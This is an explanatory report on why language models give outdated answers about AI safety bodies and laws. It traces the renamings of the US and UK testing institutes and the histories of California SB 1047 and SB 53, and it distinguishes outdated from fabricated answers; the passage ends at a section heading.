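# Outdated Knowledge of AI Safety Institutions, Laws and Company Policies in Language Models

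## What makes a model's answer outdated

Large language models are programs that learn to write and answer questions from a large body of text, which ends at some date. After that date, governments keep renaming the bodies that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) and vetoing or postponing laws about it, and companies keep rewriting their safety policies. A model can therefore present an answer as current when it was true a year ago but is false today.

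The correct answer to "Which US government body tests frontier AI models?" (the most capable models of their day) has changed twice since 2023. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute that year, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) recorded the next day. By 12 October 2026, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* appeared, the body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department,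 throughout. A news list on NIST's website still contains all three names, each in items from its own period, so a model trained on such pages is exposed to three official answers to the same question.

### How a model acquires facts, and when it stops

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which word it produces next. The training software has the model predict the next word of a passage, adjusts the weights to improve the prediction, and repeats this over a vast amount of text. If many documents name the US AI Safety Institute as the tester of frontier models, the model becomes more likely to produce that name when similar words come up. Developers then train the model further on instructions and on people's preferences between answers. An editor can't find the institute's entry in the weights and correct it, as they could in a database.

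A model's weights do not change when laws or institutions change after its training. Developers could keep training a released model on new text, but *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can be impractical for large models and risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which new material damages what the model learned before. Major updates are therefore rare, and a model's knowledge usually stays the same until its developer releases a successor.

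The *stated cutoff* is the date that a developer gives as the end of a model's training data. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 with a stated cutoff of January 2025. Lutnick renamed the US institute within weeks of the release, too late for the model's training data to cover the change. Asking a model for its own cutoff is less reliable than using the developer's statement. When Pęzik and colleagues tried this, the answer from xAI's Grok-4 was November 2023, a year earlier than the date xAI gives, and the answer from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was September 2021, although OpenAI gives a date in mid-2024. A model's *effective cutoff*, the date to which its knowledge of a subject reaches in practice, can be earlier or later than even an accurate stated cutoff.

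### Outdated, fabricated, withheld, or true of the past

A superseded fact is a statement that was once true but has since been made false by an event such as a rename, a veto or a new version. An answer is *outdated* when it gives a superseded fact as if it still held. "In early 2025 the body was the US AI Safety Institute" is a correct answer about the past, however old the model, but the same sentence in the present tense, with no date, is outdated. Sentences in news articles can become outdated in the same way. About a year after the first renaming, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the institute "is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation". That was true when the article was published, but the article alone would give a model trained on it no reason to think the name might have changed since.

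A *fabricated* answer was never true; for example, it may describe an agency or statute that never existed. Readers can often catch a fabrication with a quick search, because they find nothing. A search for the US AI Safety Institute, by contrast, turns up genuine government pages, draft guidelines and a joint test with its British counterpart. Readers who check an outdated answer against a source may therefore think it is confirmed, unless they also look at the source's date.

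A model can also abstain, which is reasonable when the question lies beyond its training data, but models differ greatly in how often they do so. Pęzik and colleagues gave each model 1,713 questions about news events and told it to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. On events after the last sharp drop in the model's accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95.1% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B only 32.2%. These rates may not carry over to questions about AI institutions. Most of the questions in the study concern events that had no earlier answer, such as the date of an actor's death, so a model that wasn't trained on the news has little basis for an answer. If an institution has been renamed, the model may give the old name instead of abstaining.

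### Five states of a model's knowledge

"Outdated" covers several situations. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by treating a fact as a timeline of holders, each with a start date and an end date. The right answer for a date *t* is the holder whose term satisfies start ≤ *t* < end. The paper then classifies answers using two comparisons. The first is whether the right answer's term began after the model's cutoff, in which case the fact has "drifted". The second is whether the model's own answer is right for the date in question, was replaced before the cutoff, was still in place at the cutoff, or does not appear on the timeline.

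The examples below are illustrative and don't come from tests. They involve one imagined model whose training text ends in January 2026, after the US body was first renamed and before it was renamed again.

| State | Question about the US body | Model's answer | Why it belongs here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | Its name in 2024? | US AI Safety Institute | The name is right for that date, which falls before the cutoff. |
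| Anachronism | Its name in December 2025? | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI had replaced this name before the cutoff. |
| Stale recall | Its name in November 2026? | US AI Safety Institute | The right name came after the cutoff, but the answer had expired even before it. |
| Obsolete-current | Its name in November 2026? | CAISI | The name was right at the cutoff and has since expired. |
| Confabulation | Its name in November 2026? | An invented agency | The answer matches no name on the timeline. |

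This report calls the answers in the three middle rows outdated and the answer in the last row fabricated. The table follows the assignment rules in the paper's appendix; the paper's main text describes stale recall more loosely, as recall of a holder who was correct during training. The paper's cases are politicians, coaches and owners. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022, named Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 (obsolete-current) and Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 (stale recall). A reader can't tell from these answers that Wolf was still governor when the model's training data ended, while Tuchel was no longer coach.

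Elbadry and colleagues restrict the scheme to discrete changes with an unambiguous right answer, in four relations: head of government, head coach, chair and owner. The scheme works well for the name of an institute but less well for a statute, whose deadlines, thresholds and duties can change while its title stays the same. A scorer who applied it to AI governance by matching names alone would pass an answer that gives the right name but the wrong duties.

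### Kinds of change, and what a stale answer costs

A plain **rename** does the least harm. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the "Super Intelligence Office". According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, programs, open solicitations and partnerships continue as before. Someone who gets the old name from a model will still have the right office in mind, but may look for it at an old web address.

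The second renaming of the US testing body comes close to being a change of name only. The duties listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match almost word for word those in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced CAISI, with "SI" in place of "AI". Work has also continued, including a partnership with the company Scale AI that dates from February 2025, under the body's first name. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports the partnership's first product under the third name.

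The first renaming also changed the centre's remit, which makes an outdated answer a more serious error. In his statement, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" carried out "under the guise of national security". He told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A model that gives the 2024 name will probably give the 2024 mission too. NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations, similarly dropped "Safety" from its name and changed its scope, though it kept some of its earlier work.

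A **veto** or a **repeal** changes whether a rule exists at all. California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, was pending until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A model that still describes it as pending may lead a developer to prepare for duties that never took effect. After a repeal, an outdated answer presents a rule as still in force. President Trump did away with his predecessor's AI policies immediately on returning to office, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The best known of them, Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, still appears by number in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code. Repealed rules stay in reference works, and so in the text that models learn from.

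A **postponement** changes a law's deadline and leaves the rest of the law intact. An outdated answer can therefore describe the law correctly but give a compliance officer the wrong deadline. The old date looks precise, and many law-firm briefings written before the delay support it. Relying on it may lead a company to spend money too early, or lead someone to complain about a breach of a rule that does not yet apply.

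An **amendment** changes part of a text but keeps its title, so the title doesn't show that anything has changed. Outdated legal knowledge can affect advice even when the user doesn't ask about the law, as an example from workplace safety shows. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in manufacturing workers called for intervention. The answer used older, less protective US thresholds, included no caveat about whether they were current, and omitted that 15 µg/dL had become the European Union's limit in 2024. This is a single example, and whether the answer counts as outdated depends partly on where the workers are. Questions about AI law are ambiguous in the same way when the user doesn't name a country.

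Companies replace their own rules by issuing a **new version**. This matters most for frontier safety policies, in which a developer sets out which safeguards its strongest models need, depending on their capabilities. If the new version drops a commitment, a model trained only on the old version will present that commitment as current, and may even quote the old wording accurately. This is perhaps the most misleading case here, because the reader may rely on a safeguard that the company no longer promises.

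**Replacement by a different instrument** can make several parts of an answer wrong at once. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, federal agencies are to set up a framework in which developers may voluntarily give the government early access to their models. A bill introduced on 10 November would instead require developers to submit certain models to the National Security Agency before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If Congress passed it, a model trained on descriptions of the current arrangement could be wrong about both whether testing is mandatory and which agency does it.

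### Could not know, or knows but does not use

Suppose that in March 2026, before the second renaming, two models answer the question about the US testing body, and both name the US AI Safety Institute. The first model's training text ends in January 2025, so it doesn't mention CAISI, and rewording the question would not produce the name except by a lucky guess. To get the right answer, someone has to give the model a recent document or use a newer model. Otherwise, the most the first model can do is date its answer or abstain.

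The second model's training text ends in January 2026 and so includes seven months in which officials and journalists wrote about CAISI. Its answer is an anachronism in the sense used by Elbadry and colleagues. Such answers made up 545 of the 3,511 that Google's Gemma-2-9B gave in their tests. But an anachronism shows only that the model could have learned the newer name, which may have appeared too rarely in the text for it to do so. To show that the model did learn the name, a tester has to elicit it with a different prompt, for instance by adding a date cue ("as of December 2025") or by asking what Lutnick renamed the institute. If the model then produces "CAISI", it had learned the newer name but defaulted to the old one, and better wording of the question or a better system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) might be enough to correct the answer.

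The latest US renaming may make this distinction harder for future models to draw. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the executive branch will not acknowledge the older term, but historical documents will stay as they are. NASA's instructions to its staff also rule out transitional language, according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. New official pages may therefore use the new names without connecting them to the old ones. A model could learn from them that CAISI and CAISSI exist without learning that one became the other. Press reports supply some of these connections,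 as FedScoop did in October when it described CAISSI as "originally the AI Safety Institute".

Sorting real answers into these two groups also requires knowing where a model's knowledge ends, and the stated cutoff is only a rough guide. If a model's knowledge of US agencies becomes sparse months before that date, a tester who relies on the date will conclude that the model failed to use information it had little chance to learn.

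## Official record: government AI institutes

"AI Safety Institute" can be a correct, outdated or fabricated answer, depending on the country and date in the question. The British and American governments have used seven names for their two AI testing bodies since April 2023. No published study appears to have tested models on these names, so a tester has to build the timeline from government pages and fill any gaps from press reports.

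| Body | Name | From | Until | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 | September 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) |
| | Frontier AI Taskforce | September 2023 | November 2023 | DSIT |
| | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | February 2025 | DSIT |
| | AI Security Institute | February 2025 | current | DSIT |
| US body | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | 3 June 2025 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
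| | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 3 June 2025 (announced) | between 29 September and 12 October 2026 | NIST |
| | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | between 29 September and 12 October 2026 | current | NIST |
| US consortium | AI Safety Institute Consortium | 2024 | 29 May 2026 | NIST |
| | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium | 29 May 2026 | by 16 October 2026 | NIST |
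| | NIST SI Consortium (press report) | by 16 October 2026 | current | NIST |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | November 2024 | by 12 February 2026 | none |
| | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | by 12 February 2026 | current | none |

### The UK institute

The UK government turned its taskforce into a permanent institute in November 2023. The institute continued the taskforce's work and numbered its February 2024 progress report as the third, because the taskforce had already issued two.

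In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's blog still carries a December 2024 post by the "UK Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", while Adam Beaumont signed the 2025 review as director of the UK AI Security Institute. The new name was still in use in July 2026, when a NIST notice on a joint test gave it in full, and the institute was publishing as AISI on 26 October. Both names shorten to AISI, so the initials don't help to date a text.

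Ministers presented the 2025 change as a turn towards national security and crime, and some later work fits that description. In July 2025 the institute explained how it tracks criminal misuse of AI, and that December it set out its approach to AI-generated child sexual abuse material. But it also continued work begun under its old name, including model evaluations, research on how AI influences people, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting). In February 2026 it also published a pilot study of AI and workplace productivity. A model whose training data covers the institute only up to 2024 will therefore use the old name but still describe much of its current work correctly.

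### The US body under its first two names

Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that the US AI Safety Institute was created in November 2023 under President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute continued to operate. In its staff and organisation news in June 2025, NIST (2025) described the change to CAISI as a plan to "reform" the institute.

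Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's primary role as "more or less the same", since it would still write guidance, help industry with voluntary standards, make agreements with developers and evaluate their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation also thought the core mission would continue under a new name. Investing News Network saw a sharp ideological break, because a body set up to assess risks and publish safety benchmarks would now concentrate on American competitiveness and foreign threats.

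The published evaluations give both sides some support. Under its first name, the US body worked with the UK institute to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. As CAISI, it published evaluations of several DeepSeek models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and tested Kimi K3 with the UK institute, all models from Chinese companies. Testing continued, but the published results were increasingly about foreign competitors. The unpublished work may look different, since OpenAI and Anthropic kept the relationships with CAISI that they had formed under Biden.

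### The "Super Intelligence" order and the third name

The exact day CAISI became CAISSI is unclear. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that Trump signed the order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" on 29 September. NIST had retitled its general AI page *Super intelligence* by the next day, and CNA used the name CAISSI on 12 October, so the renaming very probably happened within those two weeks. An answer key that calls for a single date should record this range instead.

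Besides the change of term, CAISSI's duties differ from CAISI's in one small respect. The 2025 list, as the non-profit SSTI reproduced it, had CAISI working on voluntary standards with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and other parts of the agency. NIST's current page mentions only "NIST staff".

The order, number 14434, does little more than change the vocabulary of federal correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), it amends no statute, puts no duties on private parties and contains no penalty. Trump went further in a public post on 8 October, saying that the White House regards anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY", though he named no punishment.

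For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same definition as "artificial intelligence" in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3). Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises that definition as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. It is broad enough to include ordinary software. Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* points out. A model trained before the order could easily mistake CAISSI for a body that studies such systems.

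TechRadar calls the change linguistic, which seems right for now, but it could become substantive if Congress adopts a new definition. The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send the president draft legislative language. The draft must address whether a new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one, and propose matching amendments to other statutes. No draft appears to have come out by 24 November, but the order doesn't say it must be public. Congress has not adopted a new statutory definition, so an answer claiming that one is in force would be fabricated.

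Mondaq's analysis raises the more practical problem that federal terminology may diverge from the "AI" used in state laws, international standards and company compliance programmes. A similar mismatch already affects searches, because the order leaves historical documents unchanged but some new texts rename them. *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, The Vanguard USA's account of joint guidance of 16 October, mentions the White House's "2025 SI Action Plan", which was called the AI Action Plan in 2025. Someone who searches documents from that year for "SI Action Plan" will find nothing, and may conclude that a model which used the phrase had invented it.

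Document numbers have changed too. NIST numbered an earlier report on the statistics of model evaluations "NIST AI 800-3". The draft announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is Special Publication 2400-801. ("Uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they could do without it.)

### Halted reports, changing directors and the White House

The US body kept its name in 2026 but changed in more consequential ways. In June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on frontier models, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. This comes from a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, which Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing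 internally. The White House also had it take down a May announcement of work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted security to count for more in model evaluation. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigns work on deploying frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Some officials complained that this duplicated CAISI's existing work. OpenAI called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, worried that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

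Five months later, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Taken literally, that is too broad, since NIST's website carries CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Since then CAISSI has issued the October guidance on incidents and, on 24 November, the draft on uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February. The centre still publishes guidance but seems to have released no assessment of a new model since the summer.

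CAISI's leadership has changed even faster than its name. In April 2026 the White House forced out its director, a former Anthropic researcher who had held the job for only days. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials asked him to resign, and that some of them attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic; the Associated Press reported that he was fired. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The question "Who runs CAISI?" therefore had several correct answers within a year, and a model can't be expected to give the latest one unless its training text is very recent.

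It is less clear who controls the centre, because the evidence comes from anonymous officials. On 12 October CNA relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the centre. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press, based on accounts from two former officials, described a looser arrangement in which CAISSI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office.

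Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. None of the reports describes a legal transfer, and the centre's page remains on NIST's website, so it would be premature to answer a question about its parent department by saying that it has moved to the White House.

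The Super Intelligence Force is separate from CAISSI, but its similar name adds to the risk of confusion. It is a White House group, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, that has 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI risks.

### The bill to put the US body into law

CAISI exists by executive decision, which is one reason an administration can rename or redirect it so easily. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish it in law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment so that members could settle the figure later. He also withdrew a proposal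 to lift the cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which has the same initials, CAISI. The committee voted three months before the "Super Intelligence" order, and the bill uses the older term. If Congress passed it unchanged, the statutory name would presumably prevail, because the order applies only to non-statutory documents and only as far as the law permits. But a committee vote is an early step, so a model that gives the bill's name as the current one is wrong.

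### The consortium and the international network

NIST set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2024 so that companies, universities and other organisations could contribute to measurement standards for AI safety. It grew from about 200 members to about 280. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and redirected it towards innovation and adoption, following a recommendation in the AI Action Plan. Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST asked them to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

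Safety remained on the agenda. The six task groups that FedScoop listed include one on risks and impacts, one on the bias and limitations of generative tools, and one on chemical and biological security. It is difficult to judge how much the work has changed, because NIST had published no record of the consortium's earlier meetings, goals or results. The Vanguard USA's account of the October guidance credits "Task Group 8" of the "NIST SI Consortium", which suggests that NIST soon replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the consortium's name too, and that it has either added groups or numbered them differently.

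The international network has dropped both "Safety" and "Institutes" from its name. AISI was using the new name, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, by 12 February 2026, and reported in July that the network had met under it in Seoul. AISI's February and July posts both concern good practice in evaluating AI systems. A joint test of AI agents in July 2025 also dealt with evaluation methods, so the new name describes work that was already under way.

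Some national institutes still have "Safety" in their names. The UK institute agreed in May 2026 to work more closely with the Australian AI Safety Institute, which is also abbreviated AISI. The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) had a partnership with the UK institute by May 2024, a year before the US body took the same initials. An undated sentence about British cooperation with "CAISI" could refer to either the Canadian or the US body, and newer training data alone may not stop a model from confusing them.

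## Official record: AI safety laws and executive orders

Outdated answers about institutes usually get a name wrong, while outdated answers about laws more often get the status wrong. A model may treat a failed bill as pending, a signed law as a proposal, or a postponed deadline as current. No published study appears to have tested models on these laws either, so the sentences in the last column below are predictions of what a model would likely write if its knowledge stopped at the earlier status.

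| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Earlier status | Sentence that is now false |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Dead since the veto of 29 September 2024 | On the governor's desk from 9 September 2024 | "SB 1047 is awaiting the governor's signature." |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A bill until 29 September 2025 | "California has no law on frontier AI developers." |
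| California SB 813 | Law since 9 September 2026, effective 1 January 2027 | A bill to create a state AI commission | "SB 813 would create an AI Standards and Safety Commission." |
| California AB 1405 | Law since 9 September 2026, with an auditor registry due by 1 January 2029 | Stuck in committee from August 2025 | "AB 1405 has stalled in committee." |
| New York RAISE Act | Final text since 27 March 2026, effective 1 January 2027 | Original text, law since 19 December 2025 | "The RAISE Act covers only models with computing costs above $100 million." |
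| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | A bill | "Illinois is still considering SB 315." |
| Colorado AI Act | Original start date no longer holds | Due to start on 1 February 2026 | "Colorado's AI Act took effect on 1 February 2026." |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked since 20 January 2025 | In force from 30 October 2023 | "Agencies are carrying out Biden's executive order on AI." |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Due on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Due on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 | "High-risk duties begin to apply in August 2026." |

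### The several dates of a law

A legislature passes a bill, and a governor or president signs it. The law usually takes effect later. Some of its duties may apply later still, and regulators may have to wait even longer before they can enforce them.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, on 29 September 2025, and it came into force on 1 January 2026. The state's yearly reports on safety incidents begin on 1 January 2027. The law's plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute has no fixed start date, because it becomes operative only if the legislature appropriates money for it. A model that correctly says SB 53 is in force can therefore still wrongly assume that every part of it is.

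A model may know when a law was signed but not when it took effect, because people write more about the signing. Law firms probably publish most of their explanations around then, when clients want to know what is coming. Fewer people write again when the law's duties begin. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) appeared about two months after Newsom signed SB 53 and correctly said that the law had not yet taken effect.

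Databases also introduce errors. GovBuddy, a legislative tracker, reproduces the statute in *SB 53* (2025), including its approval date of 29 September, but dates the last step in the bill's passage to 12 September. Its page on a later law, *SB 813* (2026), gives both 26 August and 9 September for a single event. Training data that included these pages would contain two dates for each law, one of them wrong.

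### SB 1047, from passage to veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. According to *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024), the Senate passed it 32–1 in May, the Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate then accepted the amended text 30–9.

The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the official summary of the duties it would have imposed. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm". From 1 January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. Operators of large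 computing clusters would have had to assess whether customers meant to train a covered model, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the definition of a covered model.

Earlier drafts of SB 1047 would have started the audits in 2028, required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and created a Frontier Model Division to receive the certificates. Wiener dropped the division and the perjury penalty in August 2024, after advice from industry. A model that describes SB 1047 as creating a Frontier Model Division is repeating a draft that was out of date before the veto.

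In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected to singling out models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and would therefore impose strict standards on even the basic functions of large systems. He accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that a California-only approach might be warranted if it rested on evidence, so it would be wrong for any date to summarise the veto as a rejection of AI regulation in general.

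Senator Scott Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that companies' voluntary commitments are unenforceable. His office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* also includes reactions from the three groups that sponsored the bill. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of a rich technology industry, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said the bill had energised young campaigners.

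Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 gives Wiener's complaint some support. That law also selects models by the computing power used to train them, and it reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. If a size threshold had been the deciding reason for his veto of SB 1047, he would have had reason to veto SB 53 too. SB 53's lighter duties seem to have mattered more to him.

"Pending" accurately described SB 1047 at several points. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) lists the bill as before the Senate Appropriations Committee in May, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists it as with the governor from 9 September. Even the CalMatters page, which marks the bill "Failed", ends its history with the entry "Consideration of Governor's veto pending". That entry reflects a procedural rule that gives legislators 60 days, not counting joint recesses, to consider a veto (California State Assembly,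 2024, agenda of 2 October). Legislators never overrode this veto, and the session is long over, but a tester who searched for the bill's last recorded action could still mark "pending" as correct.

The texts around the veto can mislead in other ways. Wiener's release opens with the veto, but its background notes still explain what SB 1047 "would require" and who supports it. Newsom's letter uses the US AI Safety Institute's correct 2024 name but calls its parent the "National Institute of Science and Technology", a name NIST has never had.

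### SB 53, and how to tell it from SB 1047

SB 1047 and SB 53 are easy to confuse. Wiener wrote both. An analysis by the California Legislature lists three sponsors of SB 53, and two of them, Economic Security California Action and Encode (formerly Encode Justice), had also sponsored SB 1047. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 on the same day of the year, 29 September. SB 1047's audits would have begun on 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 came into force.

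SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies mainly on disclosure. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

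Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, with details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also forbids frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger.

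Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year, so their frontier safety policies are no longer purely voluntary. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons of mass destruction and a model's escape from its developer's control. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of risks from models that they use internally.

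| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations, with extra duties for companies above $500 million in revenue |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Release of a risky model | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No general ban, but a large developer must follow its own framework |
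| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required, though the framework must cover the use of third parties |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General | Normally to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Checks on computing customers | Required | Not required |
| Regulatory board | Board of Frontier Models | None |

The shutdown and audit requirements help identify which bill a model is describing, whereas whistleblower protection and CalCompute appear in both. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* likewise lists the "kill switch" and third-party audits as the features the enacted law lacks. The answer "SB 53 requires a yearly outside audit" is therefore fabricated, in the sense used earlier, rather than outdated, because it combines real details into a claim that was never true of the law.

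Secondary sources can also get details wrong. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives fines of up to $10 million for repeated violations, while the statute caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the statute's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, so the 10^26 threshold could also become outdated.

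### SB 813 and AB 1405

Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit, although CIO Dive's description of the two as a framework for independent evaluation and audits could leave the impression that they do.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". The statute expressly does not require developers to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the senator's office, calls the scheme voluntary and gives 1 January as its start date. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria, so the law could be in force for a year before anyone can apply under it.

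The bill changed so much between versions that a language model could describe any of three different schemes under its number. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out the successive versions. In an early one, the Attorney General would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models. In lawsuits over injury or damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. A later version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, gave the work to a new state commission. The final text has no commission and makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

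A recently verified page can still be out of date. GovBuddy's summary of SB 813, marked as verified on 15 September 2026, still describes a commission overseeing AI development, but the final text further down the same page has no commission. A model that summarised the page from its opening lines would describe a superseded version of the bill and give it a recent date.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives 1 January 2029 as both the deadline for a public registry and the date from which only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of compliance with state law. Earlier drafts put both in 2027. The bill also seemed to have failed for a time. Its last entry in LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows that a committee held it back on 29 August 2025. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, an entry in a research database, lists the bill as not yet enacted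 but states that its summary is based on a copy from 18 March 2026, so a reader or a model given the page can see that the status may have changed.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

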